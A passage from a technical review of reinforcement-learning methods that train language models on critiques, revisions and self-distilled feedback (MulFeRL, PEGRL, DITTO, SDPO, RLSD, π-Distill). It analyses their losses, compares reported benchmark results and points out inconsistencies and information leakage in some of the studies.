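The team also tried keeping the highest-scoring half of the revisions across a whole batch of 128 questions. The win rate fell to 29%, below the 31.2% that OPPO-PersonalAI reports for the original Qwen2.5-7B. The team blames the imbalance between questions, because some kept all four revisions and others kept none. But in the batch they describe, every question still had between four and eight answers. That imbalance seems too mild to undo all of the training. Ranking across questions may also have favoured those on which the critic tends to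 give high scores.

### When filtering helps

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later method for open-ended tasks, found the opposite. It grades draft answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question, then adds the criteria the drafts most often missed to the prompt and samples new answers. These serve the same purpose as revisions, although the policy doesn't see a draft. Training keeps only the new answers that score above the drafts' average. On science questions with Qwen3-4B, this filter raised the average score from 60.44 to 63.10. Most of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

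The two losses may explain the conflict. For a guided token with unaided probability $p$, RISE-RL minimises $-\log\frac{p}{p+\gamma}$ with $\gamma = 0.1$, multiplied by how far the answer's reward exceeds the drafts' average. Differentiating gives the usual gradient $\nabla \log p$ a weight of

$$\frac{\gamma}{p+\gamma}$$

This weight is 0.91 for a token with an unaided probability of 0.01 and 0.1 for a token at 0.9. Critique-GRPO's weight falls towards zero for extremely rare tokens, but this one approaches 1. That suits good answers because the policy needs to learn their unfamiliar steps. Without the filter, however, bad answers have a negative multiplier, which allows the same runaway negative updates as dropping the importance weight. The filter prevents these updates. In Critique-Post-Edit's printed loss, clipping already removes the unfamiliar tokens that cause such updates, so a failed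 revision can lower the probability only of words that the policy might plausibly have written anyway. If the code follows the formula, failed revisions are much safer there than in RISE-RL.

Hou and colleagues also keep guided answers out of the drafts' baseline, and separate baselines scored higher than a shared one on all four benchmarks where they compared the two. They stop the guidance early in training, too. On health questions with Qwen3-14B, the average score was 70.85 without guidance, 71.06 with guidance throughout, and 73.11 when guidance stopped after 60 steps. Critique-Post-Edit has no such cut-off, and testing one would take few resources.

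Choosing when to revise may matter as much as choosing which revisions to keep. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses graded rewards for questions that do have correct answers, mostly in science. The policy writes seven drafts and revises the best one only if it still misses a criterion. Training uses Critique-GRPO's shaping function and no clipping. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over twelve benchmarks was 53.7 without revisions and 55.8 with the full method. Removing shaping lowered it to 54.5, and removing the check on whether the best draft needed revision lowered it to 53.8, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that check.

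In the same experiments, Critique-GRPO scored 50.6, below the 52.3 of ordinary GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. Bi and colleagues attribute this to revisions that differed too much from the policy's own answers, which made the policy's entropy explode.

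## MulFeRL and PEGRL, which train with the critique still in the prompt

Critique-GRPO, RLTF-SD, ICRL and Critique-Post-Edit remove the critique from the prompt before training on a revision. The alternative is to train on each revision under the prompt that produced it, as SCoRe does. This keeps the update on-policy, but first answers improve only if some of what the policy learns carries over to the original prompt.

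### How MulFeRL responds to failure

MulFeRL, the method of Li and colleagues, asks for a critique only when every draft has failed. Training on a question goes as follows.

1. The policy writes eight drafts. If some are right and some wrong, MulFeRL makes an ordinary GRPO update and moves on. If all eight are right, it skips the question.
2. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o comments on them two at a time and merges the four comments into one critique. The critique names the earliest mistake and lists steps for fixing it. GPT-4o's instructions forbid it to give a full solution or the final answer.
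3. The policy solves the question eight more times with the critique in its prompt, but without the drafts.
4. If these answers all fail too, steps 2 and 3 happen once more. MulFeRL trains on the first group that contains a correct answer, and on nothing if there is none.

When a group contains both correct and incorrect revisions, MulFeRL uses GRPO under the revision prompt. When every revision is correct, GRPO gives no signal. RLTF-SD solves this problem by subtracting the drafts' mean reward, but that wouldn't work here because every revision would get an advantage of +1, and a constant advantage produces no update on average when the samples are on-policy.

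MulFeRL instead compares the correct revisions with the failed answers from the round before, using a loss called feedback-contrastive optimisation (FCO). It gives each answer $y$, written under a prompt $c$, the score

$$s(y; c) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. It then pairs each correct revision $y^+$ with a random failed answer $y^-$ and minimises

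$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+; c^+) - s(y^-; c^-)\,]\big)$$

Here $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the prompts that produced the two answers, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is a constant. The full loss can also include a margin. The table shows which prompt each loss uses.

| Outcome | Loss | Prompt for correct answers | Prompt for failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed drafts | GRPO | Original | Original |
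| All drafts fail, revisions mixed | GRPO | With critique | With critique |
| All drafts fail, all revisions correct | FCO | With critique | Original |
| First revisions also fail, later ones all correct | FCO | With second critique | With first critique |

MulFeRL therefore never directly makes a correct revision more likely under the original prompt. After eight failed drafts, the only loss that uses the original prompt pushes those drafts down. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$ without the critique and $q$ with it. If the division by length is ignored, the average FCO update at the start of training is proportional to

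$$\frac{\nabla q}{q} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

The second term is the one that improves first answers. It is proportional to $\nabla p$ and shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, like the gradient that Nie and colleagues obtained from all-fail groups with a fixed baseline. On questions the policy almost never solves, first answers can therefore improve mainly because the model uses the same weights for both prompts.

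### First answers improved anyway

Li and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. The table gives average accuracy over their eight benchmarks, with no outside critique at test time.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.16 | 50.34 |
| SDPO | 38.83 | 61.51 |
| RLTF-FM | 39.13 | 62.78 |
| GRPO | 39.58 | 61.24 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.83 | 63.65 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's output | 44.11 | 66.22 |
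| MulFeRL | 46.26 | 68.36 |

MulFeRL beats GRPO by 6.7 and 7.1 points, and the averages varied by about 0.6 points between runs. Without the two small competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, MulFeRL still beats GRPO by 6.2 points and Critique-GRPO by 3.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparison favours MulFeRL in one respect, because it can sample 24 answers to a hard question while GRPO and Critique-GRPO each get eight. A GRPO run with larger groups would control for this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

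The fine-tuning baseline cost about as much in GPT-4o fees as MulFeRL did, and it beat every other method. This suggests that access to GPT-4o accounts for much of the gain, but the baseline's scores are puzzling. Its reported average over five runs on AMC 2023 is 47.61%. That test has 40 problems, so the average of five runs with one answer per problem must be a multiple of 0.5%.

Self-critique is a better test of how much MulFeRL depends on GPT-4o. With the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as critic, MulFeRL scored 65.62, 4.4 points above GRPO. This critic knew that the drafts were wrong but did not see the correct answer. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as critic, the score was 61.32, no better than GRPO. MulFeRL doesn't seem to need a critic stronger than the policy, but a much weaker one helps little.

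### What the ablations show

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MulFeRL | 46.26 | 68.36 |
| Critique in an ordinary prompt | 43.92 | 66.76 |
| No FCO | 42.54 | 65.96 |
| No revisions | 39.61 | 61.26 |

The version without FCO is the most informative about transfer. It uses revisions only for GRPO under the revision prompt, so the model gets no training under the original prompt on questions where every draft failed. It still beats GRPO by 3.0 and 4.7 points.

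The further gain from FCO is hard to explain with the published settings, which list $\tau$ as 0.005 and the loss weight as 0.01. With these values, at the start of training, FCO would push on an answer about 40,000 times more weakly than GRPO does in an evenly split group. If the code divides by 0.005 instead of multiplying by it, the two pushes are about equal, so the paper may have mislabelled the setting.

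MulFeRL's answer format may also help transfer. The critique goes into a fixed slot at the start of the policy's reasoning. When there is no outside critique, the policy is instructed to fill the slot with likely pitfalls and a plan, so an unaided answer can begin with the policy's own substitute for a critique. Putting critiques in an ordinary prompt instead lowered the score by 2.3 and 1.6 points. But on Qwen2.5-7B, using MulFeRL's format with other methods lowered GRPO's score from 39.58 to 37.01 and Critique-GRPO's from 42.83 to 40.79.

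Li and colleagues also tested the trained models with one round of critiques from GPT-4o. On Qwen2.5-7B, MulFeRL scored 51.72 and GRPO scored 43.83. MulFeRL's lead was 7.9 points, compared with 6.7 without critiques. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its lead was 7.3 points with critiques and 7.1 without. MulFeRL seems to have made the models better at solving the problems. If it had mainly taught them to use critiques, its lead should have been much larger when critiques were available.

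The content of the critiques mattered too. MulFeRL scored 43.05 on Qwen2.5-7B when a bare verdict replaced the critiques in both training and testing, compared with 41.44 for ordinary GRPO tested with the same kind of verdict.

### When revising better leads to better first answers

Song and colleagues found much less transfer with multi-turn GRPO, their control, which omits RLTF's additional losses. The table compares the first answers from multi-turn GRPO with those from GRPO trained on single answers.

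| Test (training questions) | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 |

In creative writing, first answers got worse on LitBench, from 6.83 to 6.41 out of 10, and better on WritingBench, from 5.92 to 6.29. The only large gain was on Binary Matrix. SCoRe, which also trains the second answer in context, scored slightly lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers in mathematics.

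A first-order approximation helps explain when to expect transfer. A small update on a revision $y_1$, with advantage $A$ and step size $\eta$, changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ under the original prompt by about

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Transfer is therefore large when the revision's gradient is large and points in the same direction as the gradient of a good first answer. In the counting problem, the policy subtracts the 16 with probability 0.9 after the critique, so an update under the revision prompt pushes that step's logit at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Under the original prompt, where the probability is 0.02, the rate would be 0.98. The policy thus learns little from training with the critique in the prompt about a step the critique has already made likely, and more about what remains difficult, such as carrying out a long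 calculation without a slip.

Binary Matrix fits this explanation. The policy must find the distance from every cell to the nearest zero, so the same procedure solves every puzzle, and most of the difficulty is in carrying it out. The untrained policy solves about one puzzle in a thousand, so all eight drafts fail more than 99% of the time and single-turn GRPO gets almost no training signal at first. Once practice on revisions produces a few correct first answers, ordinary training on drafts can build on them. In Knights and Knaves, by contrast, a critique often applies only to one puzzle, for example when it points out a claim that the draft should not have assumed.

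Shortest Path fits less well, because it also has a general procedure and a low starting score. The likely obstacle is that single-turn GRPO tends to answer "infeasible". Multi-turn GRPO's first answers probably did the same, since the two scores are almost identical. A policy that answers this way can still find the route after the critique, and multi-turn training then gives the useless first draft some credit.

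These explanations don't fully account for why first answers in mathematics improved so much more with MulFeRL than with RLTF. RLTF's revision prompt contains the failed draft, while MulFeRL's has only the critique, in a slot that the policy fills itself when it works alone. The studies also used different models, critics and numbers of samples. Running MulFeRL with the failed draft added to the revision prompt would be an easy way to test the effect of one of these differences.

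### PEGRL rewards a draft for its edits

Giving a draft credit for its revision can be useful when the revision stays close to the draft. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to machine translation. The policy translates a sentence eight times and then edits each draft eight times. The editing prompt contains the source sentence, the draft and an instruction to improve it, but no critique. Automatic metrics score the edits, and each draft's reward is the average score of its eight edits.

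With $y_0$ as the draft, $y_1$ as the edit and $x'$ as the editing prompt, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\bar R(y_0)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar R(y_0)$ is the average reward of edits to that draft. The first term trains editing and the second trains translation, each under the prompt that produced the text.

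Under this reward, a bad draft that is easy to fix earns as much as a good one. If the policy could fix every draft perfectly, all drafts would earn the same reward and the second term would vanish. The method can improve drafts because real edits are usually small, so the quality of a revision still depends on the quality of its draft.

PEGRL gives the editing term eight times the weight of the translation term because edits of a single draft vary less in quality than edits of different drafts, which makes their average a more reliable baseline. The unequal weights bias the gradient, but they worked better. After 100 steps of training on English to Finnish, the score on COMETKiwi, a learned measure of translation quality, was 56.96 with this weighting, 55.80 without the translation term, and 53.09 with equal weights.

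The main comparison is with MT-R1-Zero, which uses GRPO on single translations. Both methods sampled 72 outputs per sentence. With Qwen3-8B, PEGRL's XCOMET score was 76.49 on English to Finnish, compared with 69.79 for MT-R1-Zero, and 73.51 on English to Turkish, compared with 68.98. XCOMET was not part of the reward, so these scores are reasonable evidence that the policy did more than exploit its training metrics. GPT-5.2 also chose PEGRL's Finnish translation for 627 of 998 test items and MT-R1-Zero's for 361.

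However, PEGRL's main scores appear to be for edited translations, which take two steps to produce. Shen and colleagues tested first drafts alone in a smaller English–Finnish experiment. The drafts beat MT-R1-Zero on both COMETKiwi and chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, although only 8 of PEGRL's 72 outputs per sentence were drafts. When the researchers instead rewarded drafts for their own quality, the edited translations lost about one point on chrF++ and changed little on COMETKiwi. Practice at editing therefore seems to matter more than the unusual reward for drafts.

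Translation is a favourable case for transfer because an edit repeats most of the draft, and translating and editing require the same knowledge of Finnish. In one example, the untrained model translated a woman's fear of food waste as alarm about food being drowned. After training, one of the model's first drafts described a concern about the loss of food. Shen and colleagues say it remains unclear whether a similar auxiliary task would help in mathematics or programming.

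### DITTO trains under both prompts

DITTO, Sun and colleagues' method for simulating human behaviour, trains revisions as a separate group with the critique still in the prompt. It also trains drafts and revisions together under the original prompt, so it doesn't depend on transfer.

The same revision can get advantages of opposite sign in the two groups. Suppose two drafts each score 0.2 and their revisions score 0.5 and 0.9. The average of all four is 0.45, so DITTO makes the 0.5 revision slightly more likely without a critique. The average of the revisions alone is 0.7, so DITTO makes the same text less likely when a critique is available. This is sensible because the text is better than the policy's usual first answer but worse than its average answer with a critique.

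DITTO beats GRPO on average, but not on every task. Scores rose from 0.47 to 0.61 for choosing the reply that matches a person's style and from 0.69 to 0.80 for predicting a fictional character's decision. They fell from 0.541 to 0.512 for acting out literary characters and from 0.58 to 0.56 for reproducing pupils' mistakes. Sun and colleagues sampled 100 test items for each task, so an accuracy can have a standard error of up to 5 points, and the small losses may be noise.

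The critic, GPT-5-nano, was weaker than the trained policy on nine of the ten tasks, so DITTO did more than copy its critic's abilities. (The paper says all ten, but the task on pupils' mistakes, where GPT-5-nano scored 0.58, is an exception.) However, GPT-5-nano also judged most of the open-ended tests, and DITTO may have learned its preferences.

In Sotopia, where two agents pursue private social goals, DITTO's critiques also largely preserved the agents' ability to keep secrets, which the reward didn't directly target. Agents trained with GRPO became worse at this. The critic comments on each aspect of a conversation separately, while GRPO uses only one overall score.

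Training with the critique in the prompt may help DITTO by keeping the revisions good, a less direct benefit than transfer. On Sotopia, the quality gap between revisions and drafts widened as training went on. Without the loss on revisions under the critique prompt, the gap grew at first but later shrank, and the policy stopped improving. NLAC, which never trains revision directly, eventually lost the ability to revise at all. The DITTO result doesn't isolate the effect of the revision loss, because the only variant Sun and colleagues describe without it also leaves out training on the drafts. Removing the revision loss alone would show how much it contributes.

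## SDPO, which grades the policy's own words with a copy that has seen the feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The method adds feedback to the model's prompt and computes how likely each word of the original draft would have been with that feedback present. Training then moves the policy without the feedback towards those probabilities. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback in its prompt the self-teacher, or teacher for short. Because the policy never writes a revision, SDPO avoids the choice between training revisions under the original prompt and under the revision prompt.

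### One update

The policy writes several drafts from the original prompt $x$. The teacher gets the question and the feedback $f$, and at every position in a draft $y$ it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss adds up the differences between the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

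As before, sg marks a quantity that the gradient treats as constant. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which each candidate token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher, which is given no corrected code, lowers the probability of the part of the code that extends the range to $n$ and barely changes the probabilities of most other tokens.

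In the counting problem, suppose the draft has reached "50 + 33" and the feedback is that this sum counts the multiples of 6 twice.

| Next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.98 | 0.10 | −2.28 |
| − | 0.02 | 0.90 | +3.81 |

The SDPO loss pushes up the logit of the minus sign by 0.12, because it weights each token's advantage by the token's unaided probability. Copying revisions without that weight would push it up by 0.88. If the unaided probability were 0.0001, SDPO's push would be about 0.001 and imitation's would still be 0.9. SDPO therefore only weakly reinforces steps that the policy is very unlikely to take. In their experiments, Hübotter and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and more stable alternative that also gives unlikely tokens only a small push.

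The policy writes every word in the update without seeing the feedback, so SDPO needs no weight to correct for a change of prompt. It also takes little extra time, because the teacher can score all positions in parallel. But the teacher scores each word given the draft's words before it, so after "50 + 33 = 83" it can't show how the correct solution would have continued, as a revision would.

### A teacher that changes slowly

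The teacher and policy share weights, so each update also changes the target. When the teacher always used the latest weights, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With the teacher frozen at its initial weights, accuracy reached 48.8%.

Two compromises did slightly better. One uses a moving average of the policy's weights, $\theta' \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta' + 0.01\,\theta$, and reached 49.3%. The other averages the log-probabilities of the initial and current teachers, with a weight of 0.01 on the current one, and reached 50.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the teacher fixed, though a frozen teacher may limit the policy's improvement in longer runs.

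### Learning from other drafts

When the only feedback is right or wrong, SDPO gives the teacher a correct draft from the same group as a sample solution. SDPO then has the same problem as GRPO when every draft fails, because it has no correct draft to give the teacher. The table gives the highest accuracy reached within five hours of training.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
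|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Hübotter and colleagues report averages of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Almost all of this lead comes from chemistry. On the other four tests, SDPO averages 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%. The averages also use the highest score within five hours, so they don't show any later decline.

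SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, describe a more worrying explanation. Because the teacher has already seen the solution, it gives words like "wait" and "maybe" a low probability, and the policy learns to stop reconsidering. This shortens answers to familiar questions but could hurt performance on new ones, where the policy has to correct its own mistakes.

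### Learning from error messages

Programming provides richer feedback. A failed program may return a division-by-zero error, with the line number and the input that caused it. On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score using a quarter as many generated answers.

The policy was tested on the same problems it trained on, and its training feedback came from a random half of the final unit tests. GRPO had the same advantage, so comparing the two methods is fair. Comparing either with Claude Sonnet 4 is unfair because that model scored 40.5% without this training.

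Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on correct answers that the initial teacher had written, which is close to training on sampled revisions. The policy reached 42.7%, 6.1 points below SDPO. Song and colleagues found that training only on correct revisions was the weakest version of their method, so SDPO's lead may not hold against RLTF-SD.

The evidence for SDPO is better on problems where no revision would be correct. The researchers trained the model separately on each of nine very hard problems, using the error messages from its own failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. On most of the hard problems in this experiment, the teacher had never written a correct answer at the start. SDPO could still learn from the teacher's token probabilities,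 while a method that needs a correct revision would have had nothing to learn from.

SDPO's performance depends on how well the model uses feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Outside tests are also less favourable. When Li and colleagues reran SDPO for MulFeRL, it scored slightly below GRPO on one model and slightly above it on another.

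### What the teacher knows and the policy doesn't

SDPO makes the samples on-policy, but its target still depends on privileged information, which the teacher sees but the policy won't have in use. The loss contains no reward, so if the teacher favours a token for a bad reason, the policy learns to favour it too. For example, a teacher that has seen the solution might favour 67 right after "50 + 33 =", and SDPO would then train the policy to write a false sum.

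In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of leakage in on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a close relative of SDPO whose teacher sees a full reference solution. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on questions about images, validation accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the model referred more and more often to a reference solution that wasn't in its prompt. In one answer, it cited a supposed disagreement with the reference solution as a reason its own calculation might be wrong.

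Their explanation starts from what the best unaided policy could achieve. Write $\bar\pi$ for the teacher's distribution averaged over all the information it might have received. At each position, leaving out the preceding tokens to keep the notation short,

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[\text{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x,f)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] = \text{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) + I(Y;F \mid x)$$

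The last term is the mutual information between the next token and the privileged information, which measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on that information. This term doesn't depend on the policy, so it would remain even if the policy matched $\bar\pi$ perfectly.

Suppose the counting problem has two equally common reference solutions. One adds 50 and 33 and subtracts 16. The other starts with 100 and subtracts the 33 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. After seeing either solution, the teacher gives that solution's first step a probability of 0.9 and the other's 0.1. The best unaided policy gives each 0.5, which leaves a divergence of 0.37 from either teacher. SDPO uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it exactly, but it still leaves a gap, which is 0.51 in this example.

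The gap does no harm on average, because the gradient of a constant is zero, but it causes trouble in individual samples. At the optimum, seeing the first solution pushes that solution's first step up by 0.4, and seeing the second pushes it down by 0.4. Yang and colleagues argue that early in training, the useful part of the gradient is much larger than these pushes. Later the useful part shrinks while the pushes stay the same size, and the weights begin to store links between particular questions and their solutions.

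This explanation for early gains followed by collapse is plausible but unproven. All training on samples has noise that averages to zero, and that noise doesn't usually destroy the model. Yang and colleagues also trained OPSD at ten times GRPO's learning rate, following the original method, which would make any such noise more damaging. A run at GRPO's learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

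The mutual information also doesn't explain the most visible leakage. If the teacher tends to mention "the reference solution" whatever the solution is, the phrase is part of the average $\bar\pi$, so a policy that matched $\bar\pi$ perfectly would use it too.

### The same gap in sampled revisions

The argument carries over to revisions trained under the original prompt. Suppose every revision is correct and the policy imitates them all equally, with no importance weight. Let $C$ stand for the draft and critique, and let $\bar\pi$ now be the distribution of revisions averaged over every draft and critique that might occur. The expected loss is

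$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \text{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) + I(Y;C \mid x) + H(Y \mid x, C)$$

The final term is the randomness left in a revision once the draft and critique are fixed. Training can reduce only the first term, so the policy moves towards an average revision and the mutual information remains. The KL divergence here has the same direction as in the theorem, so the theorem fits sampled revisions better than it fits SDPO.

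The gap is small if different critiques lead to the same solution. It grows when revisions contain text tied to one critique, such as a promise not to count the multiples of 6 twice. RLTF's instruction to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique should therefore reduce the gap. ICRL's weight reduces the influence of the tokens that create the gap. Exact importance weights would remove the pull towards $\bar\pi$, but they would also remove the benefit of the critique.

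Training on sampled revisions could leak more than SDPO because a revision supplies only one target token per position. Yang and colleagues tested a version of OPSD that used only the teacher's most likely token as the target, and it leaked more than the version trained on the teacher's full distribution. But most methods that train on revisions check the final answer, which removes some bad revisions, though not those with answers copied from the critique.

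### Letting the reward choose the direction

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, RLSD, in which the reward decides whether tokens become more or less likely and the teacher affects only by how much. Each draft first gets its usual GRPO advantage $A$. Each token then gets the weight

$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}$$

and its advantage becomes $A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t, 0.8, 1.2)\big]$. In a correct draft, tokens that the teacher finds more likely get extra credit. In a wrong draft, tokens that it finds less likely get extra blame. The multiplier is always positive, so the teacher can't reverse the verifier's judgement.

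| Training | Average over five image-reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49 |
| OPSD | 52.49 |
| SDPO | 52.74 |
| GRPO and OPSD combined | 52.91 |
| GRPO | 53.86 |
| RLSD | 56.18 |

RLSD beats GRPO by 2.3 points, and according to Yang and colleagues it also beats GRPO trained for twice as many steps. It is hard to see why from the listed settings. $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 50 of 200 steps. Under these settings, the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and RLSD is ordinary GRPO for the last 150 steps. A small early change could put training on a better path, but the comparison gives only one score per method and no variation between runs.

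Yang and colleagues call RLSD leakage-free, which is too strong. The teacher can't change the sign of any token's update, but it can change the updates' relative sizes, which changes the combined update to the weights. Clipping keeps this influence small. Like GRPO, RLSD gets no training signal when every draft fails, because it only multiplies GRPO's advantages.

### Privileged information that transferred well

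Collapse isn't inevitable. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained agents with information from successful runs by the much larger DeepSeek V3.1. The information was a list of the actions taken or a hint based on them, without DeepSeek's reasoning. One of their methods, π-Distill, samples answers with this information in the prompt and can train on them under either prompt. Under the original prompt, it maximises

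$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(y \mid x')]}\,R(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')]\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x'$ now contains the information instead of a critique. The first term is the importance-weighted reward. The second makes the policy imitate the informed answers, whatever their reward.

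The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version of OPSD that keeps the reward and adds a penalty for distance from the teacher. The tasks are planning trips and serving retail customers, and the model has no privileged information at test time.

| Training | Trips, Qwen3-4B | Trips, Qwen3-8B | Retail, Qwen3-4B | Retail, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 23.9 |
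| OPSD with reward | 29.8 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, original prompt | 28.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| π-Distill, informed prompt | 28.2 | 44.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| π-Distill, both prompts | 33.8 | 41.1 | 22.6 | 30.6 |

Training on sampled answers under the original prompt beats OPSD in three of the four columns, so on-policy samples aren't always better. Training only with the information still in the prompt also worked well, and as with MulFeRL, some of what the model learned carried over to unaided answers. Here a KL penalty helped by keeping the informed answers close to what the unaided policy might write.

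Leakage did appear, since a few tokens such as "hint" were far more likely with the information than without it. Penaloza and colleagues penalised these tokens, but this made little difference to final performance. On seven unfamiliar search tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after OPSD than before it, while the 4-billion-parameter model did worse. The main scores come from the best three consecutive checkpoints, so they wouldn't show a collapse after the peak.

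Keeping the reward in the objective may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' combination of GRPO and OPSD still did worse than GRPO alone. A list of actions may also be safer than a full solution, because the agent still has to produce the reasoning itself.

### Error feedback or full solutions?

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe when the policy could work it out for itself in use. They rank bare answers and full solutions as the riskiest and error feedback as among the safest, though they warn that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. For example, the policy can learn from a division-by-zero error what to check in future programs, but learning that the answer to one counting problem is 67 doesn't help it solve the next.

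The most direct support comes from Kara and Ersoy's experiment, in which critiques of the policy's own steps beat reference solutions by 5.27 points. Robert and Qader also cite a comparison by Yu and colleagues, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra, 59.5 when it saw the final answer and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints.

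They also count SDPO's programming result as evidence for error feedback, but the teacher could see correct programs as well. Hübotter and colleagues tested error feedback and correct programs separately for 60 training steps.

| What the teacher sees | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9 |
| A correct draft | 42.6 |
| Error output and a correct draft | 48.3 |
| Error output, a correct draft and the failed draft | 44.5 |

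Error output alone did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, and a solution alone did slightly better than error output. Using both produced the large gain. Adding the failed draft made the teacher more likely to repeat it and reduced the variety of the policy's answers. RLTF's revision prompt includes the failed draft, so removing it would be an easy experiment.

Showing the teacher a correct draft can make the policy's solutions less varied, since a randomly chosen success usually follows the policy's most common method. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which this kind of self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, because the model lost some of its less common solutions.

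The broadest comparison, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026), complicates the ranking. It tested 16 kinds and sources of information on three agent benchmarks. Complete records of successful runs usually beat shorter hints. Among the hints, those that also analysed mistakes and suggested reusable strategies were often the best. None of the formats was a raw error message, so the study doesn't directly compare SDPO's feedback with full solutions.

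Adding a stronger model's reasoning to the records hurt one model, which already reasoned at length before acting. Robert and Qader describe similar results by Kaur and colleagues, in which full solutions lowered the accuracy of such models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models that did not reason at length.

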